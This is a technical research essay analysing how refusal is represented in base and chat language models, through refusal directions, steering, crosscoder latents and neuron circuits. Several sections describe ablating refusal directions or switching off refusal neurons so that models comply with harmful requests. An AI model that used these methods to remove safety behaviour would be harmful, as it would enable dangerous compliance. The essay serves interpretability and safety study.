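| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model can evidently continue a refusal but mostly lacks the tendency to start one, which chat tuning seems to supply. Llama 2's chat model began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the same instructions. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of base and chat models along harmful answers and found much larger differences over the first few tokens than later.

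If tuning connected existing abilities, we'd expect a base model to be able to finish a refusal that starts with "I apologize, but I cannot". But this ability isn't strong evidence about mechanisms, because any competent predictor of English would continue those words with something other than bomb instructions. Finishing the sentence doesn't require any link between harmful requests and refusing, whereas the 48% figure does.

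### Prompt formats and refusals from ignorance

A base model continues text, so its refusal rate depends on what kind of text the prompt seems to be. Kissane and colleagues used a different format for each model. They kept Qwen's chat template. For Gemma, they changed the responder's label from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they wrote only "USER:" before the request and "ASSISTANT:" after it. They left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, because they were concerned that the base model would pick up the behaviour from it.

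All three formats indicated that an assistant was answering. Assistants in ordinary text often decline harmful requests, so the 48% is best understood as the base models' prediction of how an assistant would respond. One reader of the results remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer refusals from a "henchman". Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates, since small changes to the prompt can change a base model's answers a lot.

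The prompt format also affects refusals in chat models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that leaving out the template tokens after the request reduced refusals of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B Instruct. Some of the gap between 48% and 90% may therefore come from giving base models a format that carries less meaning for them.

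Scoring refusals with a list of opening phrases also counts what Kissane and colleagues call *incompetent refusals*, in which the model says that it doesn't understand the request or doesn't know how to help. This is a bigger problem for base models. Du and colleagues use a similar list that includes "I don't" and "I am not", so it would count "I don't know how to do that" as a refusal. Arthur Conmy, one of Kissane's co-authors, guessed that base models refuse so often because sentences like this are very common online.

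The 3% refusal rate on harmless requests limits how many refusals ignorance can explain, because a model that claimed ignorance whenever it was unsure should also do so on some harmless questions. But people online are presumably more likely to say that they don't know how to make a bomb than that they don't know how to make soup, so a model could learn to claim ignorance mainly about dangerous subjects. Those answers wouldn't be refusals in the sense that matters for chat models. The previous section gave evidence that Gemma's chat model declines harmful requests and requests it can't answer through partly separate mechanisms. If that is also true of base models, a single refusal rate could combine two behaviours.

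### Adding and ablating the direction in base models

For the transfer tests, Kissane and colleagues computed a difference of means from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, once in the base model and once in the chat model. This gave them two directions to try in the base model. They added a direction at every token in the layer it came from, with an adjustable strength, and ablated it at every token in every layer.

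In Qwen and Gemma, adding either direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88%. It also made the base models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca, which is the better test because the models had refused almost none of these before. The wording of the answers usually differed slightly depending on which direction the researchers added.

Ablating either direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in both models. This matters more than the effect of addition, because adding a vector at an adjustable strength can push activations to values the base model never produces by itself, and so may show only how the model behaves under unusual conditions. Ablation removes a component that was already there, so if refusals stop, the base model's refusals must have depended on that component or on something else the ablation also disturbed.

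I give the second possibility some weight because Kissane and colleagues didn't use a safety classifier to rule out nonsense, as Arditi and colleagues did. They read the answers, and their published example from Gemma shows the base model complying with a harmful request after ablation. But I would expect a small base model to start producing nonsense more easily than a chat model, so it would have helped to measure how often the answers were coherent.

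### Why LLaMA 1 behaves differently

LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests, roughly as often as the other two base models on average. Its refusals tended to be short and blunt, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations.

Adding either the chat model's refusal direction or the base model's own made the LLaMA 1 base model refuse more, on both harmful and harmless requests. The chat model's direction made its refusals sound more like a chat model's, while with its own direction it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or wasn't capable of it.

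Ablating either the chat direction or the base direction, however, made no significant difference to the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, only ablating the chat direction stopped refusals. So although adding the chat direction can make the LLaMA 1 base model refuse, its ordinary refusals don't depend on that direction.

Kissane and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning changed the mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in the newer models. They also suggest that the base model might have a direction for incompetent refusals, but that finding it would require different prompts. A difference of means over harmful and harmless requests would be a poor way to find it, because the model's apparent ignorance sets these answers apart. The base model also sometimes just repeats the instruction, so its limited ability may explain part of the result.

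Ablation does little in the Llama 3.1 8B base model, as in LLaMA 1. When Du and colleagues ablated the base model's own refusal direction, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell only from 21% to 17%. Adding the same direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, well after ChatGPT, so the age of LLaMA 1's training data may not explain why ablation failed there. The comparison is loose because the drop was only four answers in 100 and the researchers did not try the chat model's direction.

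### Using the base model's direction in chat models

Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction transfers backward but not forward. Their own tables cover only forward transfer, and they rely on Kissane and colleagues for backward transfer. They ablated the direction on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones, so a successful direction should lower the refusal rate on the harmful requests and raise it on the harmless ones. The table gives the share of requests that each tuned model refused.

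| Tuned model | Test | No change | Its own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Ablation, harmful | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| | Addition, harmless | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised tuning only | Ablation, harmful | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| | Addition, harmless | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Ablation, harmful | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| | Addition, harmless | 2% | 75% | 9% |
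| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Ablation, harmful | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| | Addition, harmless | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Forward transfer clearly fails in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma. Du and colleagues count Qwen as a failure too, but ablating the base model's direction in the Qwen chat model cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as ablating the chat model's own direction did. Only the addition test gave a weak result. The Qwen chat model's refusals evidently depend on something close to the base model's direction.

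The model trained only with supervised tuning is also hard to classify. The base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, a higher rate than in the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that this model is more prone to refusing, and that later preference training may have reduced that tendency in Instruct. Ablating the base direction had no effect, but ablating the model's own direction reduced refusals only to 79%, so we can conclude little about this model from ablation.

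Directions from two tuned versions of Llama 3.1 were far more interchangeable. Ablating the supervised model's direction in Instruct reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones to 98%. Two different groups tuned these models from the same base. Either tuning this base model tends to lead to a particular solution, or both groups' training data contained similar refusals.

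In Gemma, the base and chat directions both came from layer 23 and the last token of the prompt, so a difference in layer or token position can't explain the weak forward transfer. In Qwen, both came from layer 13 and the last token. In Llama 3.1, both came from layer 11, but the base direction came from the fourth-last token and the Instruct direction from the last.

Vector length could explain some of the weak results for addition. Du and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, and a base model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests less sharply would give a shorter vector, which would steer the model less. But length can't fully explain the results in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because ablation also failed there, and ablation uses only the vector's direction.

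### What the asymmetry suggests

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a low value can't by itself explain why transfer works one way between the models and not the other. One possible explanation is that the base model's direction contains less refusal, because the base model refuses less.

Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones by a vector $t$ for their subject, and every request that the model refuses also gets a vector $d$ for refusing. If the model refuses a share $p_H$ of the harmful requests and $p_B$ of the harmless ones, then the difference of means is

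$$r = t + (p_H - p_B)\,d$$

With the refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B, this gives $t + 0.20d$ for the base model and $t + 0.98d$ for Instruct. The chat direction therefore adds nearly all of $d$ to the base model, while the base direction adds only a fifth of $d$ to the chat model. Backward transfer could then succeed and forward transfer fail even though both models use the same $d$.

The same holds for ablation. Let $t$ be (1, 0) and $d$ be (0, 1), so that a refused harmful request is at (1, 1) in either model. Ablating the chat direction, (1, 0.98), leaves about (−0.01, 0.01), so almost none of the refusal component remains. Ablating the base direction, (1, 0.20), leaves about (−0.15, 0.77), so most of it remains. This resembles the pattern in Gemma, where ablating the chat direction stops refusals in both models and ablating the base direction hardly affects the chat model.

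Forward transfer may be weak only because contrasting harmful and harmless prompts is a poor way to find the refusal mechanism in a base model that answers most harmful prompts. Weak transfer therefore doesn't prove that tuning replaced that mechanism. Comparing the harmful prompts that the base model refused with those it answered would give a better base direction.

This explanation can't account for everything in Llama 3.1, however. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two models' values of $p_H - p_B$. If $t$ and $d$ are at right angles and the same in both models, the cosine similarity between the two directions can't be lower than

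$$\frac{2\sqrt{ab}}{a+b} = \frac{2\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.98}}{0.20 + 0.98} \approx 0.75$$

whatever the lengths of $t$ and $d$. Du and colleagues found a very low similarity. Tuning must therefore have changed $t$ or $d$ as well, unless the difference in token position or noise in the base direction accounts for the rest.

Du and colleagues' results on factual knowledge make the backward transfer of refusal more striking. When they copied activations encoding facts from the base model into the chat model, the chat model nearly always used them correctly. Copying in the other direction often failed, and they conclude that tuning had developed new representations of facts alongside the old ones. If tuning had also created a new representation of refusal, the base model's later layers should often have failed to use it too, but in Qwen and Gemma they used it well.

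### Did the base models learn refusal from ChatGPT?

Readers of Kissane and colleagues' results soon asked whether Qwen and Gemma were really base models. If the models' pre-training data included ChatGPT's refusals, the base and chat refusals could be similar just because both rounds of training used similar examples.

Developers may also have added such material deliberately. The technical report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pre-training the model partly on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. According to the report, previous Qwen models were also pre-trained on instruction data. Qwen 1.5 may have learned from model-written text too, but that is a guess. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pre-training data to reduce unsafe content.

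Filtering out helpful answers to harmful requests could raise a model's refusal rate, even without adding refusals to its training data. Suppose the data contains ten such answers for every refusal, so that refusals make up about 9% of the responses. If a filter removes nine of the ten answers and keeps the refusal, the share rises to 50%. A model that learned to match these proportions would refuse much more often after training on the filtered data.

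*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) provides experimental evidence that pre-training text can have this kind of effect. Before any fine-tuning, two base models whose pre-training text included regular reflections on safety produced harmful completions in 2.92% and 1.01% of attacks, compared with 9.89% for a baseline model. The researchers wrote these reflections to produce this effect, so stray ChatGPT transcripts might have a much smaller one.

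Models from before ChatGPT are the best evidence against the idea that base models refuse only because they were trained on ChatGPT's output. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, although the web text in its training data dates from before November 2022. Llama 2's pre-training data ends in September 2022, and its base model gave harmful answers less often than the later Gemma 7B.

One reader proposed testing Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020. Kissane's team replied that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain user-and-assistant format, and often wrote nonsense. With Vicuna's system prompt, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. That prompt asks for helpful, detailed and polite answers and mentions no limits on what the assistant will do.

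The jump from 13% to 100% shows how much the apparent refusal rate depends on the prompt, but it is hard to interpret without a rate for harmless requests. If Pythia also declined to explain how to bake bread, the system prompt would have produced responses claiming ignorance in general, and the 100% would have little to do with harm.

Another reader had argued that safety filtering was the main reason base models refuse, but withdrew the comment after considering LLaMA 1. The withdrawal seems right on the question of why base models refuse at all, but the objection is much stronger against the claim that base and chat models share a refusal mechanism. Ablating the chat model's refusal direction stopped base refusals only in Qwen and Gemma, the two models that could have learned from ChatGPT's refusals. LLaMA 1 could not have learned from them, and its base model's refusals didn't depend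 on the chat direction.

Kissane and colleagues accept that they can't separate the explanations with one older model. LLaMA 1 is also less capable than Gemma 2 9B, and its developers used older training methods. Comparing two base models that differ only in whether their pre-training text includes chatbot refusals would separate the explanations.

### Newer base models

Several papers from 2026 report refusal rates for newer base models, and the rates vary widely. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, when asked 200 harmful requests directly, a Qwen base model refused 97.5%, a LLaMA one 47.5% and a Ministral one 29.5%. It suggests that safety-related filtering or examples in pre-training may explain the refusals. "Base model" has become a rather loose term, and chat tuning can add very few refusals to a model that already refuses 97.5% of requests.

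Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, tested slightly older base models on a different set of harmful requests. Llama 3 8B refused 48.0%, Qwen 2.5 7B 35.2% and Mistral 7B 15.6%. Mistral's low rate may partly reflect trouble with the instruction format, which its base model followed so unreliably that they used the instruct version instead in another experiment. The papers use different requests and scoring methods, so the difference between 35.2% for one Qwen model and 97.5% for another isn't evidence of a trend.

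Not all base models refuse harmful requests. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports results for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their intermediate versions. The base model rarely refused on a set of 60 harmful prompts, and ablating its refusal direction made a negligible difference. All four later versions refused nearly all of the prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training after the base model, there was a refusal direction for which ablating it reduced refusal, and it stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through the later stages.

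Ablating the direction was almost certain to have a negligible effect in the base model, because ablation can't remove refusals that a model doesn't produce. The result is therefore weak evidence that tuning creates the ability to refuse. Adding the direction from the supervised version to the base model would be a more informative test. If the base model then refused, its later layers could already produce refusals and lacked only the signal to do so.

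### Finding the neurons behind base refusals

Yu and colleagues looked for the neurons that produce the base model's refusals. They searched the *MLPs*, the blocks in each layer that process every token separately. They froze the model's weights and trained an on-off switch for each neuron. The training favoured selections in which the chosen neurons produced refusals and the remaining neurons produced compliance with harmful requests, and it penalised large selections.

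The resulting *refusal circuits* contained less than 1% of the model. Switching them off reduced refusals to below 1% in all three base models, and raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 48.4% to 91.2%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect on compliance. A small part of each base model can therefore determine whether it refuses or complies, at least when the rest of the model is intact.

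Some of this success is unsurprising, because the researchers optimised the switches to make the model comply without the circuit but did not optimise the random selections. With all other MLP neurons off, the circuits also refused 100% of a new set of harmful requests, but training on refusals could produce a circuit that refuses everything. A fairer control would train switches the same way for an unrelated behaviour and measure how much that circuit affects refusal.

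It's also unclear from these circuits whether chat tuning keeps the base model's mechanism. During safety training of Llama 3 8B, the base circuit and those from several training steps later had a similarity of about 0.60, measured as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. But each search started from the previous circuit, which favours similar results. Circuits found by independent searches on the same version of the model had a similarity of only 0.26. Many different sets of neurons can apparently perform the same function, so a change in the circuit needn't mean a change in how the model refuses.

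Yu and colleagues' training experiment is more relevant to reuse. They fine-tuned only the neurons in the circuit they had found before safety training, and compared this with fine-tuning the same number of random neurons. Averaged over four runs, Llama 3 8B then complied with 5.5% of harmful requests, compared to 20.3% with random neurons. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 11.3% and 19.8%. With a different training objective, Qwen's rate fell to zero with either set of neurons.

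Training just the neurons that support a base model's refusals is often an effective way to make it refuse more. This makes it plausible that ordinary chat tuning reuses those neurons, because training tends to make whatever changes reduce the loss quickly. But the experiment doesn't show that chat tuning does this, since the researchers chose which neurons could change.

### Controls that the transfer tests lack

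No one appears to have published a repeat of the chat-to-base steering test on base models from 2025 or 2026. No one appears to have run the test by adding a random vector of the same length to the base model, or a vector that represents only harmfulness.

Comparing against a random vector matters more here than it would in a chat model. If a large disturbance makes the request hard to read, a base model may well continue with "I'm sorry, I don't understand", which the phrase list counts as a refusal. LLaMA 1's claims of incompetence under steering look like this kind of response. Gemma's chat-like refusals are harder to explain as a reaction to noise. Ablation avoids this objection because it succeeds only if the phrase score falls.

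Researchers have run such controls in chat models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports that random vectors did not produce the increase in refusals that refusal directions did. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes what could be a good control for transfer. The researchers transferred refusal directions between models with different architectures, using a map from one model's activations to the other's. As a control, they sent a random vector through the same map and then removed any component along the receiving model's refusal direction. Ablating the transferred refusal direction made the receiving model comply with harmful requests far more often than ablating the control vector did, in all three model pairs, whichever way the direction was transferred.

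The chat model's direction may make the base model treat a harmless request as harmful and then predict that an assistant would decline it. In that case, steering would show that the base model associates harm with refusal, but not that it represents refusal along the chat model's direction. Steering with a vector that encodes only harmfulness would test this explanation.

In chat models, adding a harmfulness direction can cause refusals, just as adding a refusal direction can. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes the two with a task that instructs the model to reply in the opposite way to usual. On this task, adding the two directions had opposite effects on the answers. The same test in a base model would show whether the transferred direction represents harmfulness or refusal, although a base model might not follow the unusual instructions well enough.

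### The same vector, but perhaps a different route

To refuse a request, a model has to determine from the text that it should decline, and then generate a refusal. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model skips the first step. If the base model then refuses, its later layers can turn that direction into a refusal, an ability they learned without chat tuning. This doesn't show whether the base model would ever produce the direction itself when it reads a harmful request.

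Ablation shows that the Qwen and Gemma base models produce and use the component along the chat model's direction, because their own refusals depended on it. But ablation doesn't show whether two models compute the same vector in the same way. One might react to the word "bomb", while the other might combine the subject, the user's apparent purpose and the position at the end of the user's turn. Removing the vector would stop refusals in both.

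The best evidence on the route comes from *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which compares 18 pairs of base and chat models. It measures how well a simple classifier can recognise harmful requests from the outputs of attention and the MLPs, and how much each adds to the residual stream along the refusal direction. The classifiers did not systematically improve after tuning, so base models could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as chat models.

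Tuning changed how the models wrote along the refusal direction. A score for how specifically the MLPs write along it rose from 1.10 to 4.20, and the same score for attention rose from 0.77 to 1.63. Both scores rose in all 18 pairs. Contributions that had partly cancelled one another before tuning cancelled less afterward.

Chat tuning also shifted the MLPs' positive contributions to refusal toward the later layers. Before tuning, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of these contributions, about what an even spread would give. After tuning, it supplied 64%. Tuning seems to keep the base model's ability to recognise harm but substantially change which layers turn that recognition into refusal. A direction could therefore transfer well between two such models even though they compute it rather differently.

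## How the latents add up to the refusal direction

Researchers found the refusal direction and the crosscoder's refusal latents by separate methods, but the two are mathematically related. The refusal direction is the difference between two average activations. A crosscoder represents each activation as a sum of latents, so this difference is also a sum of latents. We can therefore calculate how much each latent contributes to the chat model's refusal direction, and how much comes from latents that look new.

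### Each latent's share

Let $\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}(x)$ be the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Adding it to the reconstruction gives the activation exactly:

$$h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + a^{\text{chat}} + \varepsilon^{\text{chat}}(x)$$

Now average this over the harmful requests, average it over the harmless ones, and subtract. The constant $a^{\text{chat}}$ is the same for every request, so it cancels. With $\Delta_j$ for latent $j$'s mean activation on harmful requests minus its mean on harmless ones, and $\Delta\varepsilon$ for the same difference in the errors, the result is

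$$r^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j \Delta_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + \Delta\varepsilon^{\text{chat}}, \qquad r^{\text{base}} = \sum_j \Delta_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + \Delta\varepsilon^{\text{base}}$$

The base direction has the same $\Delta_j$ because both models share one set of latent strengths. Any difference between the two directions must therefore come from the decoder vectors or the errors.

Latent $j$'s share of the chat direction is

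$$s_j = \frac{\Delta_j \left(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot r^{\text{chat}}\right)}{\|r^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$$

The shares of all the latents and the error add up to 1. A share is negative if the latent's contribution points away from the direction.

The formula shows how latents with different triggers can add up to one direction. Suppose a latent has strength 50 on requests about weapons and 0 on everything else. If a tenth of the harmful requests are about weapons, its $\Delta_j$ is 5, and if a fifth are, it is 10. Each latent's share of the direction therefore depends on which prompts the researchers choose. Gemma's stereotype latent would contribute almost nothing to a direction computed from requests about bombs and hacking. This may partly explain why the directions for different kinds of request in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* typically have cosine similarities of only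 0.4 to 0.6.

Latents for harmless subjects also contribute to the refusal direction. If the harmless set contains many recipes, a cooking latent has a negative $\Delta_j$, so the refusal direction includes a negative multiple of that latent's direction.

The identity holds for any dictionary because the error includes whatever the latents miss. The identity is therefore not evidence about refusal, and it is useful only if the error's share is small. The crosscoders that Kassem and colleagues trained with their own method explain between 72% and 80% of the variance in activations. This doesn't determine the error's share of a refusal direction, because errors that vary randomly between requests mostly cancel in the averages, while an error that occurs on every harmful request does not. We would need to measure the error in Gemma, since Minder and colleagues found that it accounts for a good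 deal of chat behaviour there.

The size of the dictionary also affects each latent's share. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged theirs more than sixfold, to about 114,000 latents, about six related latents replaced the one or two that had covered most of the effect of fine-tuning. The combined share of all chat-only latents should be more stable than any single latent's share.

### A worked example

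Suppose a dictionary has two shared latents and one chat-only latent, and reconstructs both models perfectly. The chat-only latent's base vector is 15% as long as its chat vector. This gives it a relative decoder norm of 0.925, within the range of Gemma's five refusal latents.

| Latent | $\Delta_j$ | Chat vector | Base vector | Adds to chat direction | Adds to base direction | Share of chat direction |
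|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 38% |
| Shared | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 7% |
| Chat-only | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.09, 0.12) | (3, 4) | (0.45, 0.6) | 55% |
| Total | | | | (7, 5) | (4.45, 1.6) | 100% |

The cosine similarity between the two directions is

$$\frac{7 \times 4.45 + 5 \times 1.6}{\sqrt{7^2 + 5^2}\,\sqrt{4.45^2 + 1.6^2}} = \frac{39.15}{8.60 \times 4.73} \approx 0.96$$

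The chat and base directions are almost parallel, even though the chat-only latent supplies 55% of the chat direction and only 13% of the base direction. They are close because the chat-only latent's contribution, (3, 4), points roughly the same way as the shared latents' combined contribution, (4, 1). Ablating the chat direction in the base model would shrink the difference between that model's harmful and harmless averages to 27% of its original length.

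If the chat-only latent instead writes along a third axis that neither shared latent uses, the chat direction becomes (4, 1, 5) and the base direction (4, 1, 0.75), and their cosine falls to 0.76. Ablating the chat direction would leave 65% of the base model's difference, so backward transfer would probably be weaker.

Chat-only refusal latents are therefore compatible with a transferable direction. The success of backward transfer in Gemma and Qwen is not evidence against such latents, and finding them is no reason to expect transfer to fail. Whether transfer works depends on the angle between the new latents' vectors and the part of the direction that the base model already has.

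However, this kind of change can't explain the much lower cosine that Du and colleagues found between the base and chat directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Making the third-axis latent more active also increases the 15% of it that remains in the base model, so the cosine never falls below $2\sqrt{0.15}/1.15 \approx 0.67$. Unless the lower value came from taking the two directions at different tokens, it would require latents with almost no base vector, shared latents whose vectors rotated during tuning, or a large difference in the errors.

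### Four explanations for latents that look new

If chat-only latents do supply much of the refusal direction, there are at least four possible reasons.

Chat tuning may have built new detectors for harmful requests that write to a direction the base model already uses for declining. A crosscoder can't distinguish these detectors from wholly new latents, because in both cases the base model's activations on harmful requests would contain almost none of the latent's vector.

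The latents may instead be shared ones that the crosscoder misclassified as new. In that case, the base model's activations would contain the vector at about the same size on the same harmful requests. Latent Scaling makes this unlikely for Gemma's five refusal latents, although its threshold allows them to be partly present in the base model.

Tuning could also have amplified structure that the base model already had. In that case, the base model would activate the same vector on the same requests, but more weakly. The short base vectors of the five latents are only weak evidence for this explanation.

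Finally, the base model may already predict that some characters will refuse requests, and tuning may have tied this behaviour to a new assistant persona. The change that made the model refuse might then not show up in the refusal direction. If a persona latent has strength 8 on every request, harmful or harmless, its $\Delta_j$ and its share are both 0, even if the model would not refuse without it.

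| Explanation | How much of the latent's vector the base model has on harmful requests | Intervention that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| New detectors writing to an old direction | Almost none | Adding the vector makes the base model refuse, but multiplying what is already there does nothing |
| Shared latents misread as new | About as much as the chat model | Ablating the vector reduces refusals in both models |
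| Old structure amplified | A small but consistent amount | Multiplying it, by about 7 in the worked example, makes the base model refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones |
| Old refusal behaviour tied to a new persona | An amount that depends on the character the prompt sets up | Ablating persona latents stops the chat model's refusals, although their share of the direction is close to zero |

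Multiplying a component tests amplification better than adding a vector, because it strengthens the signal only where the base model already produces it. Adding a vector introduces the signal on every request. Different explanations can also hold for different latents in the same model, so the tests would need to cover each latent separately.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The identity applies to activations at one token, and the $\Delta_j$ can be very different at the next token. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token after it. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct.

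The model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so the exceptions help distinguish how it represents harm from how it represents refusal. At each token, the researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and, separately, of accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the exceptions were closer to. Harmful requests that the model accepted were mostly closer to the harmful average at the end of the instruction, but closer to the harmless average at the last template token. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

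The directions computed at the first and second tokens had a low cosine similarity, around 0.1 in Llama 2, but both could cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Qwen2 and Llama 2.

The main evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things is the task that reverses the usual replies. The model has to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Adding the harmfulness direction made "Certainly" more common on harmless requests, while adding the refusal direction generally kept the answer at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the request. It is weaker evidence about the refusal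 direction, because "No" answers the question here rather than refusing to answer it, so that direction may represent negative replies more generally.

Harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. We'd expect this if separate detectors for different kinds of harm activated a common refusal direction, as the steering results for Gemma's latents also suggest. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Lee and colleagues (2025) traced dictionary features in earlier layers that activate the refusal direction. All of this work studied chat models, so it supports the idea that detectors write to a refusal direction, but it doesn't show that the detectors are new to the chat model or that the direction was already in the base model.

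*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also describes fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 examples to accept harmful requests. The models began to comply, but their activations on harmful requests stayed almost as close to the harmful average as before. The researchers report similar results for the refusal representation. If the models still represented both harm and refusal, later layers must have stopped turning those representations into a refusal.

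Chat tuning might do the reverse, teaching later layers to act on representations the base model already has. A crosscoder trained on a middle layer would miss this change because it would happen after that layer. But fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can probably make only shallow changes, so we can learn little from this experiment about how much the original chat tuning added.

### What refusals of different kinds have in common

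*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares requests that a model should refuse because it can't know the answer with requests that it should refuse for safety reasons.

The researchers wrote 213 sets of four prompts with matching topics and wording. Each set has a knowledge refusal prompt, a safety refusal prompt, and a control for each, with a small edit that makes it reasonable to answer. In a set about finding someone's phone number, for instance, the knowledge prompt would name a person who doesn't exist, and the safety prompt would name a real private individual. Subtracting each control's activation from its refusal prompt's, then averaging over the sets, gives one direction for each kind of refusal.

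Matching the prompts this closely should bring $\Delta_j$ close to zero for latents that respond only to topic or style. The remaining differences are more likely to reflect refusal than a direction computed from two unrelated collections, such as AdvBench and Alpaca, would be. But the researchers kept only sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended, so the results may not extend to borderline requests.

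The six models were chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a copy of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. The researchers defined a common direction halfway between the two. They split each direction, scaled to length 1, into a part along the common direction and a residual. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the residual 0.32 to 0.39.

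These lengths make the overlap look larger than it is. They follow from the cosine $c$ alone:

$$\text{common} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}, \qquad \text{residual} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - c}{2}}$$

Even two directions at right angles would each have a component of length 0.71 along their average. A cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 is still high, especially when the prompts call for refusal for such different reasons.

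The researchers also trained classifiers to separate refusal prompts from their controls. A classifier trained on safety refusals sorted the knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals sorted the safety prompts with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that the safety direction contains more of the refusal signal common to both types, while the knowledge direction contains more that is specific to knowledge refusals. The classifiers' cut-offs could explain part of the gap, because a classifier can have the right direction but a cut-off that is wrong for another kind of prompt.

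The two directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network, while features specific to each type became prominent in the upper layers. The researchers describe this as committing to refuse and then specifying the grounds. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder covers a layer halfway through a smaller Gemma model. If that model follows the same pattern, a crosscoder on a later layer might find more latents for specific reasons to refuse, and its chat-only latents might account for a different share of the direction.

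### Similar effects despite low cosines

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced which components of a model pass on the effect of a refusal vector. They found that vectors with low cosine similarity acted through nearly the same components. This is a reason not to rely on a latent's cosine similarity with the refusal direction to test whether it belongs to the refusal mechanism.

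They studied chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a network in which an edge connects the output of one component to the input of a later one, then estimated how much each edge contributed to the difference between steered and unsteered answers. In Gemma, about 900 of the 8,790 edges were enough to recover 85% of the effect of steering with a difference of means. The proportions were similar in the other two models, and the remaining edges recovered almost nothing on their own.

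For Gemma and Llama, they also trained two other steering vectors, one on examples of the desired answers and the other on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, but the sets of edges they used overlapped by about 90% or more. The edges found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random sets of edges twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

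This is possible if later layers respond to only a small part of each vector. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine of 0.2, but if later layers use only the first entry, both vectors have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this when they set 85% to 96% of the entries in their vectors to zero and the vectors kept most of their effect. Some of the most important entries were also the same across the different methods.

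Cheng and colleagues calculate overlap by dividing the number of common edges by the size of the smaller set, so even a small set entirely inside a larger one counts as complete overlap. The comparison with random sets also doesn't establish whether these edges are specific to refusal, because a vector for another behaviour, such as answering in French, might use many of the same edges if it were added at the same layer.

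In an attention block, scores determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, and values determine what it copies from them. Freezing all the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%, so the refusal vectors mostly changed what attention copied. Repeating the analysis in a base model would show whether it already has the same edges. If the chat model's edges also carried the effect of steering in the base model, that would be much stronger evidence than a high cosine similarity that the chat model reuses an existing pathway.

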